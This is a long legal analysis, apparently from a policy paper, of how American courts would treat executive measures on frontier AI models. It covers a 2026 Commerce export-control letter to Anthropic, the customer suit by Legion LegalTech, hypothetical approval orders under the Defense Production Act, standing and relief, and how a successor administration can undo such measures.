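The size of a measure like the June 2026 letter to Anthropic depends on whether the court looks at its effect or at the power behind it. Commerce would stress that the letter restricted two products from one company for 18 days. Challengers would argue that if a foreigner who uses a model on an American server receives an export, so, presumably, does one who uses an American accounting program or search engine. Commerce could then require licences for online services that earn American companies hundreds of billions of dollars a year abroad.

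Challengers have some support for this approach in *Learning Resources*, where Roberts considered the unlimited tariffs a president could impose as well as those Trump had imposed. Commerce would reply that export-control law already lets it restrict a huge range of ordinary goods, most of which it leaves unrestricted.

The challengers' strongest argument is that the claimed power is new. In advisory opinions going back to 2009, BIS had told companies that similar online services were not exports. The tobacco case is a close parallel, because the Food and Drug Administration had repeatedly said that it had no power over cigarettes before it tried to regulate them. If an agency has long denied having a power, that is good evidence that the power is not obvious from the statute.

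The government has a much stronger argument that the measure fits the agency's purpose and expertise. Congress passed ECRA to keep dangerous technology from foreign adversaries, and BIS routinely decides which technology to restrict for that reason. Requiring a licence because of a model's hacking abilities is much closer to BIS's usual work than regulating landlords is to a public-health agency's.

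The bill to give BIS power over remote access has passed only the House. This is better evidence than a bill that nobody has voted on. But in *West Virginia*, Congress had declined to adopt the policy itself, whereas here the House has strongly supported the bill and the Senate may simply not have acted on it yet.

The national-security setting helps Commerce most with Kavanaugh, Thomas and Alito. Gorsuch would ask whether the president has any constitutional power over the subject apart from the statute. Del Terzo (2026), in *Article I and the Major Questions Doctrine After Learning Resources*, applies that approach to export controls and concludes that a president has no independent power to stop a company from selling civilian technology abroad, but may have some over technology with clear military uses. A model that can break into computer networks and also do everyday writing tasks fits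 both categories. Gorsuch might therefore apply the major questions doctrine, but less strictly than he did to tariffs.

Del Terzo also suggests that the controls on advanced chips may be vulnerable because they affect hundreds of billions of dollars of trade. That gives too much weight to the amount of trade, because licensing chip shipments is ordinary export control and ECRA is more specific than IEEPA, as Del Terzo acknowledges. The letter to Anthropic affected much less money but relied on a much stranger definition of an export.

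Commerce's best argument is that Congress wanted export controls to keep up with technology, and that a foreign spy can now get dangerous help from a model without obtaining a copy. The best reply, which is close to Kagan's argument about the 99 actions, is that the usual kinds of export move an item or reveal technology, and remote use of a program does neither. Any of the six justices in the tariff majority could accept that reply without mentioning the major-questions doctrine.

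A letter as broad as the one in June would probably lose in court, perhaps two times in three, but nearly always because of the meaning of "export". The major-questions doctrine might change the outcome one time in ten. It would be even less likely to defeat a licence requirement for sending a model's weights abroad.

### An order that no frontier model be released without approval

Suppose a president forbids developers to release any frontier model until a federal office approves it. Without a statute behind it, the order would fail for the same reason as Truman's seizure of the steel mills, so the president's lawyers would look for one. The most promising is probably the DPA, whose allocation power the president may use in any way he or she considers "necessary or appropriate to promote the national defense".

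They could make a respectable argument from those words. The choice belongs expressly to the president, as it did in *Algonquin*. A power to allocate can include a power to forbid. During the Korean War, officials used allocation orders to stop manufacturers from putting scarce copper into many household goods. The government would add that a model able to attack power grids is plainly a matter of defence, that only a few companies would need approval, and that officials cannot recall a dangerous model's weights once a developer has published them.

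The copper orders also show what is wrong with the argument. Officials kept copper out of household goods so that arms factories could have it. Withholding a chatbot from the public does not give the armed forces any more of it, so this order would not serve the DPA's purpose of securing supplies. The president would also have to make the DPA's finding of scarcity, and it is hard to see how an unreleased model could be scarce in that sense.

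The economic stakes would be very large. AI companies earn hundreds of billions of dollars a year, and the leading developers depend on regularly selling new models. Federal officials would control the timing of every important release and could block any of them. In the DPA's 76 years, no president has used it to require approval of a new consumer product.

Congress requires federal approval before companies can sell new drugs or operate nuclear reactors, and the detailed statutes that require it set out what officials should look for and the procedure applicants follow. Tariffs are a close comparison because Congress also gives presidents power over them explicitly and with limits. A judge would find it hard to believe that Congress created a licensing system for AI in 1950 without including criteria for granting licenses.

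Pending legislation would help the challengers a little. In September 2025, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced a bill to bar developers from deploying advanced AI systems unless they take part in a federal testing programme. Congress has not passed it. The bill shows that members of Congress regard mandatory testing as still undecided, though the government could fairly say that this proves nothing about the DPA.

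The government's main answer to these objections would be national security, which would probably not be enough. Roberts's opinion in *Learning Resources* rejects the idea that judges should read a statute more generously because the problem is enormous. He wrote that there is "no major questions exception to the major questions doctrine". Kavanaugh's exception also fits poorly, because the order would control what American companies sell to Americans. Thomas would find the order especially hard to uphold, since he thinks only Congress can make the rules that deprive people of the use of their own property.

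Kagan's group would give the government its best chance of avoiding the doctrine. In *West Virginia* and *Nebraska*, its members read broadly worded statutes as granting broad authority and accused the majority of inventing an obstacle. But Kagan defended the EPA's plan partly because fighting pollution was that agency's job, whereas no official has an established job of approving software under the DPA.

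The nondelegation doctrine would also favor a narrow reading of the DPA. If the power to allocate materials included deciding which inventions the public may have, the Act would give officials almost no guidance on how to decide. The Court could avoid that problem without striking down the Act by holding, much as it did in *Gundy*, that Congress had granted a narrower power.

An order like this would fail at least nine times in ten. A president would have a better chance with a short delay for one model after an actual attack, if there were evidence that the armed forces needed the time to protect their own systems. Judges would be much more reluctant to block such a delay during a crisis, though the government would still have to explain how holding back a product counts as allocating it.

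## Bringing a challenge: standing, review, free-speech claims and relief

Even a measure that goes far beyond its statute stays in force until someone entitled to sue does so, keeps the case going and asks for relief a judge can grant. In June 2026 Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer, sued over the Commerce Department's export-control letter. The case ended before a judge ruled on the letter, and it ran into most of the obstacles any challenger would face.

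### Legion's complaint

Legion is a San Jose company that makes drafting and case-management software for lawyers, using Anthropic's models. Some of its developers are Canadians who work from Canada, so the letter of 12 June barred them from Fable 5. Legion's American staff lost access too, because Anthropic switched the model off for everyone.

Legion filed its complaint in the federal district court in Washington on 23 June. The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026) reported that Legion asked the court to vacate the letter and planned to seek a preliminary injunction. According to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026), Legion claimed a contractual right to use Fable 5 and alleged that Commerce had exceeded the Export Control Reform Act (ECRA), the International Emergency Economic Powers Act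 (IEEPA) and the Administrative Procedure Act (APA). Legion also said it had instantly "lost the latest tool at the centre of its development", according to The Star's *Anthropic customer sues US over losing access to Fable AI model* (2026).

Commerce withdrew the letter a week later, and Legion dropped the suit once it regained access. According to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, Diana Shutzer, one of Legion's lawyers, said the case was about whether an agency can shut off AI services "without warning, without evidence, and without process". No court has ruled on that question.

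### Who is injured enough to sue?

Federal courts decide only real disputes, so a plaintiff needs standing. It must show a concrete injury, that the defendant caused the injury, and that a ruling would probably remedy it. A developer ordered to stop selling a model easily meets this test.

Legion's position was harder, because Commerce had not ordered it to do anything. Legion could probably have defeated an argument that Anthropic caused the loss by choosing to cut off Americans whom the letter did not cover. In *Bennett v. Spear* (1997), the Supreme Court allowed suits over injuries caused through a third party if the government's act had a "determinative or coercive effect" on that party. Anthropic could not tell which users were foreign, so the letter left it little choice. Legion's loss was also at least as predictable as the one in *Diamond Alternative Energy v. EPA* (2025), where the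 Court let fuel producers challenge emissions rules that applied only to carmakers, because fewer petrol cars would mean lower petrol sales.

A foreign employee of Anthropic in San Francisco who could no longer work on the models would also have standing, and people inside the United States can generally invoke the Constitution whatever their nationality. A foreign developer in Toronto could show the same injury but would have a much weaker case, because the Court held in *Agency for International Development v. Alliance for Open Society* (2020) that foreigners abroad have no First Amendment rights. The developer's American employer would be the better plaintiff.

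States can sue if their own agencies lose a model they use. They have more trouble relying on lost tax revenue, which the Supreme Court described as a weak kind of injury in *United States v. Texas* (2023). They can sometimes rely on danger to their residents. In July 2018 the State Department let the company Defense Distributed publish computer files for 3D-printed guns, and eight states and the District of Columbia sued three days later. The government replied that arms-export law protects national security and world peace, not the domestic concerns of states. But a plaintiff's interest need only fall "arguably" within what the statute protects, and Judge Lasnik rejected the government's argument in *State of Washington v. United States Department of State* (2019) because guns that metal detectors miss would threaten people in those states too.

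Those states wanted stricter export controls. A state that feared attacks on its hospitals could try the same argument if Commerce stopped restricting a model good at hacking, but the state would have to overcome a clause in ECRA that the older arms-export law lacks.

### Can a court review the measure?

The APA gives most challengers their right to sue an agency, but it does not cover the president, and *Dalton v. Specter* (1994) limits other ways to challenge presidential action. Senator Arlen Specter and others sued to stop the closure of the Philadelphia Naval Shipyard, arguing that officials had violated the base-closing statute's procedures before the president approved it. The Supreme Court held that a president who exceeds a statute does not automatically violate the Constitution, and that courts cannot review a decision that a statute leaves to the president's discretion. In *Anthropic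 PBC v. U.S. Department of War* (2026), Judge Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California relied on *Dalton* when she rejected one of Anthropic's claims against Trump's directive.

It therefore matters who makes the decision. If Commerce issued a reporting rule under the Defense Production Act (DPA), developers could probably challenge it under the APA, because the DPA exempts its regulations from the APA's sections on rulemaking but not from those on judicial review. If the president personally decided which reports were "necessary or appropriate, in his discretion", government lawyers would cite *Dalton* and argue that courts could not review the decision.

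Challenges are much harder to bring under ECRA. It exempts the functions officials exercise under it from the APA's sections on rulemaking and judicial review (50 U.S.C. 4821). After Judge Lasnik's ruling, the first Trump administration moved control of the gun files to the Commerce Department, and the states sued again. In 2021 the Ninth Circuit ordered that challenge dismissed because Congress had barred review. Legion's APA claim would probably have been dismissed too.

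That leaves constitutional claims, which courts will hear unless Congress has very clearly barred them, and claims that an agency acted *ultra vires*, meaning beyond its powers. The ACLU of D.C. (2026) takes a broad view of *ultra vires* claims, arguing in a brief about disability law that federal courts have an inherent power to stop officials from exceeding their statutory authority.

The Supreme Court's view is much narrower. In *NRC v. Texas* (2025), Texas and a landowner challenged a federal licence to store nuclear waste. The Court held that an *ultra vires* claim requires an agency to have violated a specific prohibition in a statute, not just to have made a mistake about its powers. The claim is also unavailable if Congress has provided another adequate route to court or has ruled out every other form of review. The Court compared such claims to a "Hail Mary pass", a desperate long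 throw in American football.

The D.C. Circuit had already applied a similar test to ECRA in *Changji Esquel Textile v. Raimondo* (2022). Commerce had put a Chinese textile company on its export blacklist over alleged forced labour. The court rejected the company's claim because Commerce had not plainly broken a clear and mandatory limit.

This makes it harder to challenge a letter like the one Anthropic received. A judge free to choose the best reading of ECRA would probably hold that using a model online is not an export. Under the *NRC* test, the same judge might let the letter stand, because a definition of "export" is not a specific prohibition. On that claim alone, the challengers' chance of winning is probably closer to one in three than two in three.

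Legion had a better claim for this purpose. According to the Harvard Law Review essay, Legion argued in its complaint that Anthropic's models are "informational materials". IEEPA exempts such materials, and the exemption also limits section 4817 of ECRA, which Commerce had cited. The exemption is the kind of specific prohibition that *NRC* requires, although it is doubtful that it covers access to a model. ECRA's ban on licence fees would similarly help anyone who challenged the government's taking a share of chip revenue.

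The government would reply that section 4821 bars all judicial review, even of a clear violation. Challengers would answer that Congress removed only the Administrative Procedure Act's procedures and left courts the power to enforce ECRA's own limits. The text slightly favors the challengers, but the Ninth Circuit's ruling shows that judges may readily read the exemption broadly.

A developer could also ignore the letter and defend itself if the government prosecuted, though few executives would risk 20 years in prison to do so. In a prosecution, the court would have to decide whether there had been an "export", and it would resolve serious doubt in the defendant's favour.

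| Measure | Most likely way into court | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Presidential order to agencies | Suit against the officials who carry it out | Discretion that a statute gives the president |
| DPA reporting rule | APA | Broad wording of the information power |
| IEEPA ban run by Commerce or the Treasury | APA, as in the TikTok cases | Deference on the emergency |
| Export-control letter or rule | Constitutional or *ultra vires* claim | ECRA's exemption from the APA |
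| Exclusion under 41 U.S.C. 4713 | Petition to the D.C. Circuit | Deference on military procurement |
| Informal request to delay a model | First Amendment claim | Proving coercion |

### How a short order can escape judgment

A court normally dismisses a case as moot if the dispute ends before judgment. Officials can therefore avoid defending a doubtful measure by withdrawing it. In August 2025 Attorney General Pam Bondi tried to put a federal official in charge of Washington's police. Bloomberg Law's *DC Drops Suit Challenging Bondi Order in Takeover of Police* (2025) reports that she rescinded the order on the day the city sued and the city later dropped its case.

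Courts recognise two exceptions that could have helped Legion. Under the first, a case continues after the defendant voluntarily stops the challenged conduct, unless the defendant makes it "absolutely clear" that the conduct will not recur. In *FBI v. Fikre* (2024), the government had taken a man off the No Fly List and declared that it would not relist him based on the information it then had. The Supreme Court unanimously held that this was not enough, because the declaration did not rule out relisting him if he did the same things again.

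The other exception is for wrongs that are "capable of repetition, yet evading review". The measure must be too short-lived for the courts to review in time, and the same plaintiff must reasonably expect to face it again. The letter to Anthropic lasted 18 days, and the Supreme Court has treated even two years as too short for a case to run its course. Legion would have struggled to meet the second condition. Commerce could have argued that it acted because of one flaw in one model's safeguards, that Anthropic had dealt with the flaw, and that nobody could predict which model Commerce might restrict next or whether Legion would be using that model.

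Legion's best reply would have been that Commerce withdrew the letter without giving up the power it had claimed. It could also have cited *Del Monte Fresh Produce v. United States* (2009), in which the D.C. Circuit heard a complaint about delays in licensing trade with a sanctioned country even though the licence had already arrived. Legion had perhaps an even chance of preventing the case from being dismissed as moot. Anthropic would have had a better chance, since it keeps releasing more capable models and the government had already acted against it twice in four months.

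Two recent decisions make it somewhat harder for officials to end a case by replacing one order with another. The Pentagon listed the drone maker DJI as a Chinese military company in 2022 and again in 2024, both times without advance notice. The D.C. Circuit (2026) held in August that a later listing did not make DJI's challenge moot. Four days afterwards, the court applied the same reasoning to Hesai, a Chinese maker of laser sensors for cars, because the old listing might still be hurting Hesai's reputation and the Pentagon might again list it without a hearing. These decisions would not have helped Legion much, because Commerce had restored everything Legion had lost, whereas the Pentagon kept listing DJI and Hesai.

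### Is a model speech?

Constitutional claims matter more in export-control cases because statutory claims are difficult. The most obvious constitutional claim is that the First Amendment protects a model as it protects a book and, according to some courts, a computer program.

The argument that code is speech comes from the encryption disputes of the 1990s. Daniel Bernstein, a mathematics graduate student, wanted to publish an encryption program, and the government told him he needed an export licence. In *Bernstein v. Department of Justice* (1999), a Ninth Circuit panel held that source code is speech because programmers use it to explain ideas to each other. The full court withdrew that opinion when it agreed to rehear the case, but the government relaxed its rules and no final ruling followed. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), which remains good law in the Sixth Circuit, the court also held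 that the First Amendment protects source code. But it accepted that code also makes computers carry out tasks, so the government may regulate it more easily than a pamphlet.

Defense Distributed made the same argument about its gun files but was less successful. As Lasnik recounts, a Texas judge refused to let the company publish the files while its case continued. The Fifth Circuit affirmed in 2016, citing "a very strong public interest in national defense and national security", without deciding whether the files were speech.

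The analogy is good for research papers about a model and for the source code that trains or runs it. It is weaker for weights, which raise the same difficulty here as under IEEPA's exemption. Weights that let their owner run a hacking tool have a lot in common with a file for printing a gun. A court would probably give published weights some protection but apply intermediate scrutiny, as in *Junger*. The government would have to show that the restriction served an important aim unrelated to suppressing ideas and did not restrict much more speech than necessary.

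A model's answers look most like speech, but it is disputed whose speech they are. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a suit over a teenager's death, a federal judge in Florida declined at an early stage to treat a chatbot's output as protected speech. Developers reply that they choose what a model will and won't output, much as an editor does. Users can make a simpler argument from Americans' right to receive information, even from abroad, because a company such as Legion wants the text whether or not anyone "spoke" it.

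The government would cite *TikTok v. Garland* (2025), in which the Supreme Court assumed that free-speech rules applied to a forced sale of the app, used intermediate scrutiny and upheld the law unanimously. But Congress passed that law after studying a specific problem, China's access to Americans' data. Commerce's letter had no such backing, and it is so broad that it would probably fail even intermediate scrutiny, though a control limited to help with cyberattacks would probably pass.

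### Needing permission first

Courts are especially hostile to rules that make people get official permission before they speak. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a film censorship case, the Supreme Court required any such system to reach decisions quickly and to provide prompt review by a court, where the censor must justify the ban. The *Bernstein* panel thought the encryption rules failed this test because officials had almost unlimited discretion, an application could remain with the president indefinitely, and the applicant could not challenge a refusal in court.

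Export licensing still has much the same defects. ECRA's exemption from the APA protects Commerce from ordinary claims, but it also helps a developer argue that the licensing system lacks the safeguards *Freedman* requires.

This argument works best for someone who wants to publish weights or a paper. Commerce would say that licensing a commercial service is like approving a drug, which isn't considered censorship. That comparison is persuasive for a model that runs or breaks into computer networks, but less so for one that mostly writes text, and frontier models do both. A general approval system would therefore be more likely to survive a challenge if officials tested for specific dangerous abilities, had to decide by a deadline, and did not consider the opinions the model expressed.

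### Having to report

Making someone speak can also violate the First Amendment. *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985) sets a lenient test for some commercial disclosures. The government may require them if they are factual and uncontroversial, reasonably related to a legitimate aim such as preventing deception, and not unduly burdensome. In that case, the Court let Ohio require a lawyer who advertised "no fee unless you win" to mention that losing clients might still owe court costs.

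The size of a training run and the score on a cyberattack test are facts, but a developer's estimate of how likely its model is to cause a catastrophe is closer to an opinion. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), the Ninth Circuit blocked parts of a California law that made social-media companies report how they define and handle hate speech and extremism. The court reasoned that the law forced the companies to take positions on contested subjects. Developers would make the same argument against a duty to explain which risks they consider acceptable.

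*Zauderer* may not apply to a DPA report, because the developer sends the report to officials in confidence and isn't advertising anything. The government would argue that businesses have always had to answer official questionnaires, and that doing so burdens speech even less than the disclosures *Zauderer* covers. That is probably right for test results, but officials would run a greater risk of losing a free-speech challenge if they asked about a developer's views on AI policy.

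### Pressure without an order

Officials may try to persuade private parties, but the First Amendment bars them from coercing those parties in order to punish or suppress someone else's views. In *NRA v. Vullo* (2024), New York's financial regulator had urged insurers to stop doing business with the National Rifle Association, a gun-rights group. The NRA alleged that she had also privately offered one insurer leniency over unrelated violations if it helped. The Supreme Court unanimously let the NRA's suit go ahead. To distinguish persuasion from coercion, judges look at the official's power over the listener, the wording and tone of the message, and how the listener understood and reacted to it.

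*Vullo* closely fits an official who tells defence contractors to drop a developer because of its public statements. It fits the voluntary testing framework less well. Officials who ask a developer to hold back a model have plenty of power over the developer, which may well take the request as a threat. But if the officials are worried about hacking, they are not obviously punishing anyone's views. A developer would have a much better case if officials had asked it to change how the model answers political questions.

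Customers would find it particularly hard to establish standing. In *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024), social-media users complained that federal officials had pressed companies to remove their posts. The Court held that the users lacked standing because the companies had often acted for their own reasons and the users could not link particular removals to particular officials. An AI developer's customers would face the same problem if it delayed a model after a private call from an official.

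### When the evidence is secret

The Fifth Amendment guarantees due process before the government takes away liberty or property. In *Hesai Technology Co., Ltd v. United States Department of Defense*, Judge Garcia (2026) explained that before officials make a final decision to label a company a security threat, they must tell it what unclassified evidence they plan to use and let it respond, at least in writing. They can keep classified evidence secret. They can postpone the hearing only for a specific reason, not because national security is important in general.

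The Pentagon argued that a company with advance notice might hide its ties to China by moving assets or disguising its ownership. Garcia was unconvinced, because the Pentagon had already listed Hesai once and the company knew it was under scrutiny. Hesai also did not have to prove that a hearing would have changed the result, because it had not seen the evidence in time to answer it.

Anthropic got less notice than this. The letter took effect at once, and the government published neither the letter nor its reasons, as Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* pointed out. Commerce would have had a better excuse for acting without notice than the Pentagon, though, since attackers can use a gap in a model's safeguards within hours. A court might well accept an immediate restriction followed by a prompt hearing. Eighteen days without a hearing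 would be harder to justify, although Commerce could argue that its talks with Anthropic served the same purpose.

Legion could not have relied on much of this. In *O'Bannon v. Town Court Nursing Center* (1980), the Supreme Court held that nursing home residents had no right to a hearing when the government stopped funding their home, because the decision affected them only indirectly. A developer's customers are in a similar position.

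### What a winning plaintiff gets

A company that wins on due process may gain little more than a hearing. The D.C. Circuit sent Hesai's case back to the Pentagon without cancelling the listing. Judge Lin granted Anthropic broader relief because she had found that the Pentagon broke the statute as well as skipping required steps. She allowed both vacatur, which cancels an agency's act, and an injunction, which forbids officials to repeat it. Vacatur alone would not have stopped other agencies from carrying out Trump's directive.

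In *Trump v. CASA* (2025), the Supreme Court held that federal judges probably lack the power to issue universal injunctions, which protect everyone whether or not they sued. An injunction may go no further than is needed to give the plaintiff complete relief. The Court left open whether the APA still lets judges cancel a rule for everyone, and lower courts have continued to do so.

This is a serious limit in export-control cases because ECRA makes the APA unavailable. If Legion had won, the judge might have ordered only that Commerce let Anthropic serve Legion. Anthropic could then have restored that one account while millions of other customers waited. If Anthropic had sued and won, an injunction against enforcing the letter would have restored the models for everyone, because Anthropic was the letter's only recipient.

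If a rule covers every frontier developer, each company might need its own injunction. Class actions remain possible after *CASA*, but there are too few frontier developers for a natural class, so they would more likely sue together. Customers are numerous enough for a class, but their injuries differ. Neither developers nor customers can expect much money, because the federal government is generally immune from claims for lost profits of this kind. Legion therefore had no obvious way to recover its losses from the shutdown.

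A preliminary injunction is often the only relief that arrives in time, and national security concerns help the government most at that stage. In *Winter v. NRDC* (2008), the Supreme Court let the Navy continue sonar training that might injure whales, because the interest in a trained fleet plainly outweighed the harm. The D.C. Circuit reasoned similarly in April when it left Anthropic's exclusion in place during the litigation.

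Judges defer to officials' predictions about danger, and they did so even in a free-speech case, *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010). They are not supposed to defer on what a statute or the Constitution means, but a judge who has accepted that a model could help an enemy attack a power station may be more reluctant to rule that Congress gave no one the power to stop it.

### Why developers often settle

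Anthropic did not join Legion's suit. When reporters asked about it, the company pointed to an earlier statement that it was "grateful to the administration for their ongoing partnership" in resolving the matter. Anthropic then recovered its models through private talks.

The timetable explains much of this. In its dispute with the Pentagon, Anthropic won a preliminary injunction in San Francisco 17 days after suing, which is very fast, but waited 171 days for judgment. The D.C. Circuit took 200 days even on an expedited schedule, and ruled against Anthropic. If Anthropic had sued over the June letter the day it arrived, an equally quick injunction would have come one day before Commerce gave way.

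A developer that sues also has to deal with the same officials afterwards. Anthropic was preparing to go public, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO set for blastoff in key test for AI boom*, and investors dislike open disputes with regulators.

Developers are less helpless than Londoño (2026) suggests in *The White House’s Approach to Frontier AI Might Be Worse*, which calls informal dealing of this kind "essentially undisputable". Anthropic sued the Pentagon within two weeks of the February ban, when negotiations had failed and the government was threatening billions of dollars of its revenue. It held back in June because officials were offering a way out. A developer is most likely to sue when it can't get a deal, so officials have good reason to offer one if they want to avoid a ruling on a doubtful power.

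## Making a measure outlast the president who issued it

Trump revoked the order behind Biden's reporting requirement for frontier models on his first day back in office, and his Commerce Department stopped enforcing Biden's AI Diffusion Rule less than four months later. These were Biden's two main measures on frontier models, and no court had ended either. Even a lawful measure can disappear quickly, and how quickly depends largely on the legal form its author chose.

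### What a successor has to do

A president can revoke a predecessor's executive order, memorandum or proclamation by signing another one, without giving notice or reasons. Either the government or the developer can leave a voluntary agreement almost as easily. A proposed rule binds nobody, so an agency can withdraw it or never finish it.

An interim final rule already binds companies, and an agency must issue another rule to repeal it. The agency can do this quickly if it has a lawful reason to skip public comment again. To repeal an ordinary final rule, the agency usually has to take public comment again and give its reasons.

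In *FCC v. Fox Television Stations* (2009), the Supreme Court held that an agency changing its policy must acknowledge the change and give good reasons for the new policy, but need not prove that the new policy is better. The agency owes a fuller explanation if it now contradicts facts it found earlier, or if people have come to rely on the old policy. The Federal Communications Commission had long tolerated a single swear word in a broadcast before it began to treat one as indecent, and the Court upheld that change, five to four.

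The first Trump administration failed that test in *DHS v. Regents of the University of California* (2020). It had tried to end a programme under which about 700,000 people who had arrived in the country as children could stay and work. Although the programme rested only on a 2012 memorandum, the Court ruled against the government, five to four, because officials had not considered keeping part of the programme or how much people relied on it. The government could have tried again with better reasons, but the programme was still running when Trump left office.

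A president who wants an AI rule to last should include specific factual findings in it and issue it early, so that companies spend money on complying before a successor takes office. If the Commerce Department found in 2027 that frontier models can help attackers shut down power stations, a successor who repealed the resulting rule would have to explain what had changed.

Export controls have much less of this protection because *Fox* and *Regents* both applied the Administrative Procedure Act (APA), which mostly does not cover action under the Export Control Reform Act (ECRA). The next president's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can therefore repeal a chip rule without seeking public comment and with little risk of losing in court.

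Congress can cancel a rule too. Under the Congressional Review Act of 1996, agencies must send each new rule to Congress, which then has about 60 days in session to pass a resolution of disapproval. Senators cannot filibuster the resolution, so a simple majority is enough. The president must then sign it, or Congress must override a veto. If the resolution takes effect, the agency may not reissue the rule in "substantially the same form" unless a new statute allows it. Because presidents seldom sign resolutions against their own administration's rules, Congress uses the Act mainly after the presidency changes party, against rules from the last months of the old administration. In 2017 it cancelled more than a dozen rules issued under Obama.

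### Quieter ways to end a measure

A successor can also leave a measure on the books and stop applying it. In *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985), the Supreme Court held that courts generally cannot review an agency's decision not to enforce, though it left open what would happen if an agency abandoned its duties altogether. Statutes can go unenforced too. The law against TikTok took effect on 19 January 2025, two days after the Supreme Court upheld it. The next day, Trump told the Justice Department not to enforce it for 75 days, and he kept extending the pause until a deal over the app's American business closed a year later.

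Officials can also deprive an office of money or staff. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that Congress appropriated "up to $10 million" for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) for fiscal 2026, which sets a maximum but no minimum. A Commerce Secretary who disliked testing could leave posts vacant or give the testers other work without revoking anything.

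In a licensing system, officials can keep the requirement but change which applications they approve. Since October 2022, exporters have needed a licence to send the most advanced chips to China. Under Biden they could expect a refusal, but the Trump administration approved nearly 580,000 H200s.

### What happened to Biden's AI order

When Trump revoked Biden's Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025, he cancelled the instructions that agencies had not yet carried out. Commerce was no longer directed to collect reports from developers and cloud companies, and it finished neither of its two proposed rules. On 23 January, Trump issued a second order directing officials to review what agencies had done under Biden's order and to suspend, revise or rescind whatever conflicted with his own AI policy.

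By then the agencies had been working for almost fifteen months. Commerce had sent out its surveys, and the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) had published guidance on the risks of generative AI. A revocation can't take back answers the government already has, and companies could keep using the guidance if they found it helpful.

Other parts of the programme survived because they had a separate legal basis. In 2024 the White House budget office told agencies to appoint chief AI officers and check risky uses of AI. Trump's budget office replaced those instructions in April 2025 but kept the officers and many of the checks. The National AI Research Resource, which gives academics access to computing power, began as a pilot in 2024 under Biden's order. In June 2026 the House Science Committee voted 29–0 for a bill that would put it into law, according to Roll Call.

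The AI Safety Institute survived under another name. Biden's officials created it to do much of the order's testing work, but it relied on NIST's own statutes, so revoking the order neither closed it nor cancelled its agreements with developers. Its first director left in February 2025, and that June Commerce renamed it CAISI and focused it more on national security and competition with China. The institute probably survived partly because the new administration could change its aims and still use its testers.

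### The AI Diffusion Rule

Biden's Commerce Department published the Diffusion Rule on 15 January 2025, five days before he left office. The rule required licences to export advanced chips and the weights of the most advanced models. A legal decision from Congress's audit office, GAO's *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), describes it as a framework for controlling the global spread of advanced AI.

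The rule divided the world into three groups. Eighteen close allies could get chips with few restrictions, and countries under American arms embargoes, including China, could expect a refusal. Roughly 150 countries came in between, and most of them had a national quota of 790 million units of total processing performance through 2027. At about 15,800 units for an Nvidia H100:

790,000,000 ÷ 15,800 = 50,000 chips

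That is about half the cluster size set by Biden's reporting threshold. Operators could get chips beyond the quota if Commerce approved their data centres' security. In *Trump Is Repeating Biden's AI Mistakes*, an article in the libertarian magazine Reason, John Villasenor of the Brookings Institution called the limits on countries such as India and Brazil "byzantine and problematic".

The control on weights applied to closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Matthew Mittelsteadt of the Cato Institute told Reason that no model had yet reached that threshold. The rule also directed chip suppliers to treat certain large training runs by foreign customers as a warning sign, and to check whether sending the resulting weights to their destination would require a licence.

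Biden's Diffusion Rule took effect on 13 January, just early enough to escape the freeze that new presidents put on unfinished rules. But companies did not have to comply with most of it until 15 May, which left Trump time to drop it first. On 13 May, Commerce announced in a press release that it was rescinding the rule and had told its officials not to enforce it.

The press release did not repeal the rule. GAO points out that one version said Commerce had "announced" a rescission and another said it had "initiated" one, and Commerce later explained that it had only begun the process. In February 2026, BIS sent the White House a final rule meant to repeal parts of the old one. It withdrew that rule about two weeks later, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026).

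Senator Elizabeth Warren had meanwhile asked GAO whether the press release was a rule that Commerce should have sent to Congress. Commerce argued that it had only told the public how it would use its discretion. GAO disagreed in May 2026. An agency may decide which cases to pursue first, but Commerce had excused every company from the entire rule and had predicted a "significant positive impact on the marketplace". GAO concluded that the press release altered companies' rights and obligations.

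GAO had the better argument but no way to enforce its decision. It cannot give Commerce orders, and most courts refuse to hear claims that an agency broke the Congressional Review Act. Congress could have cancelled the non-enforcement policy only with Trump's signature or a two-thirds vote in each house. Exporters had more reason than Commerce to heed the decision. The law firm Pillsbury warned them afterward that the Diffusion Rule was still legally in effect and that ECRA has a five-year limitation period.

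BIS repealed most of the rule on 19 November 2026, 18 months after the press release, as part of the interim rule on rented computing power. In theory, an exporter that broke the old rule in June 2026 could still face a penalty until June 2031, more than two years into the next presidency. The exporter could argue that Commerce had publicly promised not to enforce the rule, and a court would probably accept that.

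A later president can bring the rule back because BIS repealed it. If Congress had cancelled it in early 2025, BIS could not have issued a similar rule without a new statute.

### A handover in January 2029

Suppose a president who opposes Trump's AI policy takes office on 20 January 2029, with the measures of late 2026 all still in force. The table gives rough dates.

| When | Measures within reach | What the new administration must do |
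|---|---|---|
| Day one | Executive orders on testing, state laws and "Super Intelligence"; the chip tariff; rules not yet published | Sign revocations and a freeze |
| First weeks | The voluntary testing framework; CAISI's agreements; letters to single companies; the Pentagon's "any lawful use" policy | Send notices or new instructions |
| First months | The November 2026 chip rule and other export controls | Draft a new rule and get other departments to agree |
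| Until about May 2029 | Any rule that an agency sent to Congress after about August 2028 | Pass a resolution in both houses |
| One to three years | Final rules under the APA, such as a reporting duty under the Defense Production Act (DPA) | Propose a repeal, take comments, give reasons and defend them in court |
| Several years, if ever | Statutes, such as the duty to report certain investments in Chinese AI | Pass a new law, usually with 60 votes in the Senate |

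The August 2028 date depends on how many days Congress sits that year. An outgoing administration that wants to protect a rule would be wise to finish it by June.

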